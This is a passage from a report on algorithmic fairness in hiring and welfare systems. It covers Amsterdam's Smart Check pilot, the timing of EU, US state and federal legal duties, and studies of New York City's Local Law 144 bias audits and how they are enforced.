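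The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse could reconstruct all this because Amsterdam was unusually open. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. But it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data. The public register is less informative. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the city's claims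 that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

### Whether the pilot escaped the dilemma

Smart Check is some of the strongest evidence for the knowledge problem. The city had time, money, expert advice and a fairness test on real applications, and it still drew the wrong conclusion about which groups the model would disadvantage. Without the pilot, it might have put the model into general use based on fairness results that were already out of date.

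But it isn't clear that the city had to use the model on people to learn this. The first test exposed the bias, but the city then judged its correction on the same old applications, and a correction that fits one set of records can fail on another. If the city had run the reweighted model on applications from early 2023, again with experts checking the flags and no consequences for anyone, it might have seen the reversal before the pilot. If so, the city needed fresh data rather than deployment. Such a test would have missed only reactions to the live system, such as investigators treating a flagged case more suspiciously.

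The city seems to have avoided the control problem because its use of the model was still corrigible, in roughly Collingridge's sense. It stopped about three months after the pilot ended, having exposed fewer than 1,600 people to the model. It still had its caseworkers, and no other system or budget had come to depend on the software.

A pilot alone doesn't produce that result. DUO also ran pilots, learned in 2010 that its selection was skewed, and went ahead anyway. Amsterdam, by contrast, had chosen a fairness measure in advance, collected the figures and made fairness a condition for continuing. Its politicians also knew from recent scandals what could happen if they ignored a warning.

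Amsterdam only partly escaped the dilemma, because it withdrew the model without repairing it and nobody established why the bias had changed direction. Applications went back to the caseworkers, and the city had already measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In that sense, the control problem in this case affects the older process.

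Some of the people affected would object to the question itself. The Participation Council had opposed the model before any bias test, arguing that it put everyone under suspicion to find a few. It didn't need to know which groups the model would wrongly flag to make that argument. Liebert and Schmidt similarly argue that people can assess a technology's purpose before they can predict its effects. By this standard, the city knew enough to stop in March 2022, when stopping would have cost even less.

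### Discovery and repair times

The four histories differ most in the time between the first warning and a response.

| System | First use | Who found unfairness, and when | What changed | Time from discovery to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis (IBM, Microsoft, Megvii) | Unknown; on sale by spring 2017 | Researchers, spring 2017 | New versions | 66 to 190 days after the researchers told the companies | Unknown |
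| Facial analysis (Amazon, Kairos) | Unknown | Researchers, August 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Health-risk score | Unknown; scores studied date from 2013–15 | Researchers, by 2019 | Corrected version tested with the manufacturer; adoption unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Student-grant profile | Pilots in 2009, national use in 2012 | People at DUO, 2010; journalists, 2023 | Withdrawn in June 2023; penalties reversed and damages offered | 13 years to withdrawal; compensation until 2030 | About €141 million |
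| Smart Check, first version | Never used on live cases | The city, May 2022 | Training data reweighted | Less than a year | Part of the total below |
| Smart Check, reweighted version | Pilot in 2023 | The city, 2023 | Abandoned in November 2023 | About three months after the pilot ended | About €535,000 for the whole project |

The two costs are not directly comparable, because Amsterdam's figure covers building and testing a model, while the Dutch government's covers repayments and damages. They do suggest that the greater expense lies in compensating people after the harm is done. Compensation for eleven years of unfair checks costs more than 250 times as much as the whole of Smart Check, even though the student-grant profile was by far the simpler system.

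An average repair time calculated from such a table would be misleading, because the table omits unfairness that nobody finds. Suppose 100 systems are unfair. Outsiders can see the fault in 40 of them and get 30 of these corrected within a year. The fault is hidden in the other 60, and only 5 of these are found and corrected, after ten years each. A researcher who collected the 35 known repairs would report an average of at most a little over two years, while 65 systems went on treating people unfairly. Such hidden faults are plausible. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

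The use of well-known cases biases the table in the other direction. Journalists and academics write about failures, especially large ones, while a provider that finds a biased label before release and quietly replaces it gets no coverage. The table therefore probably contains too few early discoveries, as well as too few faults that nobody ever found. How far the two errors cancel out is unknown.

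The cases also lack a proper comparison group. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier measurements. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during Amsterdam's pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. A better design would have randomly assigned incoming applications to the model or a caseworker, and had investigators judge the flags without knowing which had raised them. Amsterdam would then have learned whether Smart Check was less fair than the process the city went back to.

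## The stages at which current laws bind

Amsterdam tested Smart Check voluntarily. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tried to make such testing compulsory, and the stages they chose show when they expected people could find and correct unfairness. Their laws are weak evidence of whether they were right, because several of the main duties have never been in force. As of December 2026, the European Union has postponed its fairness duties for hiring software until December 2027, and Colorado has repealed its own before they took effect. Apart from a few local rules, such as New York City's yearly bias audits, American employers mainly face liability for discrimination after it has happened.

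### Duties before release under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The hotel software would be high-risk if the provider sold it in the EU.

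The earliest duty applies at the data stage. The amended wording, published as the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to set out their assumptions about what their data measure. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce any they find. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The hotel provider would have to write down that it treats a supervisor's rating as a measure of ability, the assumption an auditor most needs to question. It would also have to consider whether its records, which come mostly from group A, suit the applicants it will rank.

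Legislators evidently thought providers could know about such faults early, and the experiments on labels and underrepresentation support that view. But Article 10 doesn't specify how much bias is too much or require providers to obtain a second set of ratings.

At the model stage, providers must test a high-risk system before releasing it, using metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. (This requirement is from the Act's original text, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University.) Fixing the metric beforehand stops a provider from trying several and reporting the most flattering one. But the provider can still choose any metric that suits the system's purpose, including one that shows no gap, such as false-negative rates based on the supervisors' ratings.

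The provider also checks its own compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, systems for hiring, credit and most other Annex III uses go through "internal control", without an outside assessor. The Commission can change this if it finds that self-assessment works badly and that there are enough qualified assessors. Until then, the provider, which has a commercial interest in passing, carries out the only compulsory check before release. Providers must keep their technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, so an inspector could still question the labelling long after the hotel chain started using the software.

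### Duties once a system is in use

Some deployers must assess a system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must send the result to a public authority and update it if the facts change. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover a hotel chain, which could start ranking applicants without this assessment.

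Amsterdam would probably have had to assess Smart Check under this rule. The assessment only has to describe risks, not measure them, so the city's first bias test went well beyond it. The Dutch student-grant profile was the simplest system in the case histories and did the most documented harm. It would probably have fallen outside the Act, because an introductory recital excludes from the definition of AI any system that only applies rules written by people.

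All deployers of high-risk systems, including the hotel chain, must monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also assign trained people who can override the system's outputs. Legislators saw this power as a safeguard, but at the hotel chain the recruiters' overrides widened the gap between the groups. The Act warns about people trusting a system too much but doesn't specifically require anyone to count overrides by group.

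The provider has a separate duty under Article 72 to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules. These duties address what remains unknown until deployment. A good monitoring plan could include a quarterly check for fairness drift, but the Act sets no frequency. The Commission's guidance and template for such plans are due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first providers will need them.

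Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become its future inputs, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a lending rule lowered borrowers' credit scores without the model learning anything. A provider might have to consider that effect when it examines its data under Article 10, but Article 15's feedback rule would not cover it.

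### Testing on real people before release

The Act also provides for pilots by requiring each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox. A provider that follows its agreed test plan in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, but must still compensate anyone it harms. Article 59 lets some sandbox projects reuse personal data that organisations collected for other purposes, but only for listed public interests such as health and public administration. This could cover a city's welfare model but not a hotel chain's hiring model.

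Article 60 allows tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. The provider needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people it tests the system on. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so corrigibility is a legal requirement at least during the test.

Six months may be too short for a fairness audit. A chain that receives 500 applications a week would collect 13,000 in that time, slightly fewer than the roughly 14,000 an audit needs when group B makes up 5% of applicants. If half the applicants refused consent, it would have only 6,500. A full year would be enough if a little over half agreed, but applicants who agree to a test may differ from those who don't.

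### Why the EU delayed its high-risk duties

Most of these duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have postponed them until the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act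 will take full effect.

Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that standards bodies were late in turning the Act's general requirements into technical specifications and that many countries had not set up authorities to enforce them. Without standards, the hotel provider could have built its tests around selection rates and then learned that regulators expected it to compare error rates. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

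Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the reforms are "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone those requirements without fixing them. People who want stronger protection can object that the delay leaves applicants without the Act's safeguards for longer. A chain with 500 applications a week will assess nearly 35,000 people in the additional 16 months, and the provider will have no duty under the Act to examine the software's training data for bias.

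The case for delay also depends on regulators learning something in the meantime. They learn little about unfair hiring just by waiting, and the Omnibus postponed the duties that would have made providers look for bias and monitor their systems. It also gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes. By December 2027, providers should have better standards, but regulators may know little more about how unfair existing systems are.

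### Permission to use sensitive data

The AI Act's new Article 4a could help auditors sooner by letting more firms use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. European privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose when strictly necessary. Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The extension already applies, so firms can prepare for duties that don't yet bind them.

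For the hotel chain, this removes one obstacle to checking its final selections by ethnic group, but only under strict conditions. The chain must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also keep the sensitive data from "other parties", which may prevent it from sharing applicants' ethnicity with the provider. The provider, which knows how the model works, would then have only the chain's summary figures to show whom the model disadvantages.

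Firms must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that comes first. Deletion protects people's privacy, but an auditor who later doubts the correction can't repeat the test on the same records. Amsterdam needed fresh data to discover that its correction had failed, so this loss may matter less if firms in the chain can collect new data each time. Article 4a does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so the remaining ignorance about bias may be a matter of choice.

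### Systems already on the market

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new duties apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the EU regulation's recitals, a provider that has sold even one unit of a given type and model by the deadline can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the new requirements. The delay has given providers 16 more months to get hiring systems onto the market under this exemption.

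The exemption therefore protects entrenched systems, and it can also discourage repairs by raising the control cost for systems that nobody had to check before release. Suppose the provider of an exempt system discovers that the supervisors' ratings are biased. New ratings and a retrained model would cost $50,000, but if the authorities consider this a significant change, the provider must also spend $150,000 on complying with the Act. The repair would then cost $200,000, four times what a provider that already complied would pay.

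The number of systems that stay exempt depends on how often providers redesign them. A simple scoring model could go unchanged for a decade. A provider that builds on another company's language model will probably have to switch models when that company retires it, and might then lose the exemption. Legislators accepted that public bodies might keep old systems for a long time, so they required providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. Private employers have no such deadline. European equality and privacy law still applies to exempt systems, so a rejected applicant could sue over an old system if she could find out what it had done.

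### Changes approved in advance

Repairs can be expensive even for systems that comply with the Act, because a provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements, whenever it substantially modifies the system. Under Recital 128, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

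American regulators of medical devices have developed this idea further. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before manufacturers can sell them, and significant changes often need another review. In December 2022, Congress authorised the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under FDA guidance issued in December 2024 for devices that use AI, a plan has three parts:

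1. A description of each change the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for making the change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the criteria for passing them.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If an updated model fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review if it is significant enough to have needed one before.

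The surgical models studied by Davis and colleagues show why this could matter for fairness. The pneumonia model's miss rate was 18 percentage points higher for women than for men. Suppose a manufacturer has a correction that lowers the women's rate to the men's, but a new review would take three months. If 100 women a month develop pneumonia after surgery, the uncorrected model would miss 54 more cases than the corrected one during that wait, which an approved plan could avoid.

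A plan can also let a manufacturer repeat a mistake without a new review. If the plan's only test were overall accuracy, successive updates could leave gaps between groups open, as some of the surgical models' updates did. The protocol would have to limit the gap between groups, and the manufacturer would have to keep the previous version in case an update failed in use.

This is a legal form of corrigibility, because it makes a device easier to change after release. But unlike Collingridge, the FDA asks manufacturers to forecast which changes they will need. A plan to retrain on data from newer patients works for drift, since manufacturers can foresee that patients will change. It wouldn't help with a fault nobody expected. Changing what a device predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-risk score, would probably fall outside most plans. The European exception has a similar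 limit and involves less scrutiny, since the provider of hiring software would assess its own plan.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and many deployers to manage risks and carry out yearly impact assessments. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state moved the date to June 30 after criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 while a legal challenge was pending. On May 14, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, and the original law never took effect.

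Colorado's new AI law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It focuses instead on notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the law will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. In December 2026, a hotel chain in Denver therefore has no duties under the 2024 law or its replacement.

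Colorado has moved from preventing unfairness to helping individuals discover and contest it. Human review may help an able applicant whom the software wrongly rejected, but she can't learn from it whether the software rejects people from her group more often. If the reviewers favour the same applicants as the hotel's recruiters did, review could widen the gap between groups.

One new rule may indirectly encourage testing. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a firm's own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions. A provider that trained on biased ratings could not pass its liability to the hotel chain, and the chain could not pass on liability for its recruiters. Each firm would then have a reason to check the part of the process it controls.

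Colorado's experience also bears on when to regulate, because opponents defeated the duty before anyone could observe whether it reduced discrimination or what it cost. This resembles Callander's warning that an industry may become strong enough to block the rules regulators need. But the federal government also opposed the law, so the industry's influence can't be separated from that of national politics.

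### California's rules on automated hiring

Since October 1, 2025, the California Civil Rights Council's employment discrimination regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems. Employers may not use a system that unlawfully discriminates against applicants or employees, even unintentionally, and must keep data from the system for four years. The EU Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months, unless other law or the system's purpose requires longer. A small employer with a few dozen applicants a year could therefore delete its logs long before there was enough data to audit.

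The Council's regulations make bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, but do not require employers to do it. A court can consider how good, recent and thorough the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about the results. The rule binds at deployment, but a sensible employer would start preparing its evidence when it buys the software. The rule also addresses the failure at DUO, where staff noticed a problem and carried on, because an employer that ignored its own results would have a weaker defence.

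California's privacy agency has separate rules on automated decisions about employment and other significant matters. From January 1, 2027, covered businesses must notify people before using technology to make these decisions, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Applicants in California should then more easily learn that software assessed them, though they still won't see how it assessed other applicants.

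### Less federal enforcement of disparate impact

Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to eliminate the doctrine wherever the law allowed. In September, the EEOC decided to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone, according to an internal memo obtained by the Associated Press. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's 2026 opinion on Title VII and the EEOC's plan to withdraw its guidelines continue that policy.

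Applicants can still sue employers under Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact, and they may be able to sue software providers too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant rejected from more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software employers had used to screen applications. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

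A private lawsuit is a poor substitute for an agency investigation. An applicant sees her own rejection but not the selection rates, and she may not know that software was involved. Federal law still prohibits much of the same unfairness, but people are now less likely to detect and prove it.

### Testing in advance or paying afterwards

American law relies on the threat of liability to make employers test, which works only if the threat is credible. Suppose the hotel chain thinks there is a 20% chance that its software discriminates. An audit costs $25,000 and has a 90% chance of catching the fault early enough to avoid $400,000 in damages. If any fault the chain missed were certain to lead to a successful lawsuit, the audit would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × $400,000, or $72,000. If the chance of a successful lawsuit is below about 35%, the audit costs more than it saves.

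A compulsory test is better suited than liability to hidden unfairness, such as biased ratings, because it doesn't depend on applicants discovering the fault. It is worse at finding faults that emerge in use, such as the recruiters' overrides. Liability covers both kinds of fault in principle, and it lets the employer choose the cheapest way to avoid them.

The two approaches also work together. Records from early tests help courts decide what a provider should have known, and notifying applicants makes lawsuits more likely. But employers sometimes fear that testing for bias will produce evidence against them. California reduces that fear by letting employers use good testing in their defence, though it doesn't protect those who find a problem and fail to act on it.

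### The duties by stage

The table sorts these duties by when each rule is set and when scrutiny takes place, as Gillis and colleagues do. It adds a row for plans because a deployer can assess how it intends to use a system before there are any results.

| What the duty governs | Checked before training | Checked between training and deployment | Checked after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No compulsory check | EU data rules, through the provider's self-assessment (from December 2027 for hiring) | EU authorities' inspection of the provider's records |
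| Trained model | Impossible | EU testing, with reassessment after substantial changes; FDA review of medical devices and their change plans | Evidence of testing in Californian discrimination cases; less harmful alternatives under Title VII |
| Plans for use | No compulsory check | EU rights assessment by public bodies, lenders and some insurers | Updates to that assessment |
| Results in use | Impossible | Impossible | Title VII; California's ban on discrimination; New York City's yearly audit; EU monitoring; Colorado's notice and human review (from January 2027) |

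Three of the five empty cells are impossible combinations, and legislators left the other two empty. None of these laws requires a provider of hiring software to show anyone its labels before training, when replacing them would be cheapest. A provider can ask for supervision at that stage by joining an EU sandbox, but a provider that doubts its own data has little reason to volunteer.

The laws in the middle column also restrict hiring software less than the table suggests. The EU entries rely on providers to check their own hiring systems, and the FDA's powers cover only medical devices. No law in the table requires an independent auditor to approve a hiring system before release, or limits how large a gap between groups the system may show at that point.

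Assessment is also optional when deciding whether to build a system at all, which was the Participation Council's question about Smart Check. Article 27 would require Amsterdam to assess the effect on applicants' rights only before first use, when the city would already have paid for the model. The article does not require the city to consult the applicants.

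## Studies of developers and employers under fairness duties

Unlike legal texts, studies of developers and employers can show whether these organisations learn about unfairness, or act on it, once a duty applies to them. The longest record comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Academics, civil liberties researchers and state auditors have checked what employers did. Interviews with developers add an explanation, missing from public records, of why teams that suspect a problem put off dealing with it.

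### What Local Law 144 requires

The city council passed the law in 2021. It took effect in January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) didn't begin enforcing it until July 5. Employers can't use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool.

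The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the Uniform Guidelines' selection ratio, but calculated on the tool's output. An audit of the hotel software would therefore report 0.89 and miss the recruiters' overrides.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers use the median as their cut-off, and the same scores can produce a lower ratio between groups at a higher cut-off. The published ratio could therefore be above four-fifths while the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is below it.

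The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to correct anything. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two hotel chains could rent the same software and only one would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law* that they fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

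The audit must come before an employer starts using a tool, but it usually depends on results from earlier use. Auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records, they can use test data, which is any data not from real use. So the law mostly addresses the deployment stage, and the evidence about a new tool is weakest before the first customer has used it.

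### A search for audits at 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had published anything. They combined 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates with employers from a pilot study and the country's top 100 internship providers. They then removed businesses far from New York, which left 511, and drew a random sample of 391.

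In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for each employer's audit and candidate notice as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. That figure may be too high for employers in general, because the pilot had been a search for published audits. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about hotels or warehouses.

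A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or have read the results and kept them private. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but can't calculate the share of covered employers that don't, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

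They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two of the other three supplied an audit. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers did the same, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Stopping must have been fairly easy for these employers. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure how fairly people choose without the software.

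### What the published audits reveal

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings may be compatible. The audit reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

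Neither figure describes hiring tools in general, because employers choose what to publish. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study by Groves and others, in which people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for a legally required audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

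Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could matter by supposing that all x of the unknown applicants belonged to one group, whose selection rate would then lie between

selected / (known applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (known applicants + x)

The hotel software shortlisted 155 of 1,000 applicants from group B and 175 of 1,000 from group A, a ratio of 0.89. Suppose another 200 applicants didn't state their group. If all of them belonged to group B and the software rejected them all, group B's rate would be 155/1,200 and the ratio would fall to 0.74. If it shortlisted them all, the ratio would be 1.69. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. They accept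 that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted a fifth of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. Leaving out these groups is statistically sound, but it means that audits include no ratios for the people whose outcomes they can measure least reliably.

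Some test data had no connection with real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the scores, and others in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Pooling results across jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose 500 people from each group apply to the hotel chain for reception jobs and another 500 from each for cleaning jobs. The software selects 100 from group A and 60 from group B for reception, a ratio of 0.6, and 250 and 280 for cleaning. Pooling the two jobs gives totals of 350 and 340, a ratio of 0.97. A trade-press article by Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study in which tools passed bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

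The audits can't show whether tools became fairer, either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. Few reports gave a version number or other sign of whether the vendor had changed the tool. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

### How the city enforced the law

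Wright and colleagues point out that the law relies on complaints and gives applicants no right to sue. Applicants who don't know that software assessed them can't complain about it. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes an audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog. The audit covered the two years to June 2025. DCI has an interest in the subject because it carries out many of the bias audits.

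According to a technology firm's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the agency received two complaints in those two years. The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble detecting breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

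The 17 problems matter for the dilemma because they were in public documents. More careful reviewers could have found them without a forecast or access to a model. The employers that had posted nothing were harder to assess, and the agency faced the same uncertainty about them as the Cornell students did.

Enforcement may now be changing. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the city agency that enforces Local Law 144 around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the mayor has given the agency more money and staff, and that it has set up a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises its clients to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation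 and protections* reports that his strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. But in August 2026, an article from the legal foundation WLF (2026) still described "enforcement gaps" under Local Law 144. It is too early to tell whether stricter enforcement leads employers to repair their tools, stop using them, or argue harder that the law doesn't cover them.

### Why an employer might keep an audit private

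Publishing unfavorable audit results gives applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the penalty for breaking Local Law 144 could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but the law is unclear about whether this applies per tool, per job or per applicant.

Suppose the hotel chain's audit finds a ratio of 0.7, and that publishing it would raise the chance of losing a $400,000 discrimination case by 5 percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is $20,000. If the city would impose the full year's penalty, not publishing is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is below about 4%, or below about 11% at the minimum penalty of $500 a day. An agency that receives one complaint a year is unlikely to catch many employers.

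The safest course for an employer may be never to commission an audit, because an employer that doesn't know its ratio can't leak it and can truthfully say it knew of no problem. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance and compare it with pollution control, where firms have tried to evade monitoring. From outside, it can look like Collingridge's knowledge problem, but it won't go away with time because someone benefits from it.

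Burrows describes the federal retreat from disparate impact as an attack on a foundational protection. The retreat could leave employers with less to fear from federal investigators, which would make it less risky to publish an unfavorable audit but also give them less reason to correct the tool.

### What developers say about fairness work

Employers mostly rent their tools, so the people who could correct a tool often work for another company. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, on projects in 23 countries. They used a guide of 15 open-ended questions and grouped the answers by theme. Participants had six months to 18 years of experience, with an average of about four and a half years, and most worked in teams of 4 to 12.

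Their answers suggest that developers often notice warning signs at the data stage, such as groups missing from the data, unbalanced samples and doubtful labels. Experiments show that auditors can find these faults before deployment. But one of the study's research questions was how fairness concerns arise early in a project, so participants had less reason to mention problems they learned of after release.

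Participants who noticed a problem didn't reliably work on it. They used techniques such as rebalancing and cleaning data, but inconsistently, and often without writing down fairness requirements for the system. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. When time ran short, participants frequently put model performance, deadlines and unfinished features ahead of fairness.

Collingridge expected people to leave a technology alone early on because they didn't know what to change, so his argument would not predict this kind of delay. These developers at least suspected what to change when changing it would have been cheapest, but their teams spent the time on other work. If the hotel provider's engineers doubt the supervisors' ratings in March and the sales team has promised a release in April, new ratings will have to wait, however little they cost.

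The study is less informative about who can order a change. Only two of the 26 participants had managerial job titles, so most could describe a deadline but probably had little power to move it. Boufaied and colleagues cite earlier research in which business goals came first and teams treated fairness as optional. In New York the question involves more than one firm, because an employer can order an audit of a tool it cannot alter. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every audit name the people who reviewed its results and explain how the organisation decides what to do about those results.

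An older study suggests that some of these obstacles have lasted. Kenneth Holstein and others interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for a 2019 paper. As Boufaied and colleagues summarise it, researchers at the time concentrated on correcting algorithms, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting better data and with auditing systems when they had little information about which groups people belonged to. Four years later, New York's auditors also lacked this information, even though a law required the audits.

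Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) offer another reason for delay in *Fair by design*. They argue that people usually assess fairness just before or just after deployment, because these are natural pauses in a project and the system affects nobody before deployment. By then, developers tend to treat the symptoms of unfairness instead of its causes. The argument is conceptual and doesn't count how often this happens, but it fits the hotel provider well, since a test just before release could lead it to adjust the cut-off and leave the supervisors' ratings alone.

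### Whether audits make harmful systems look acceptable

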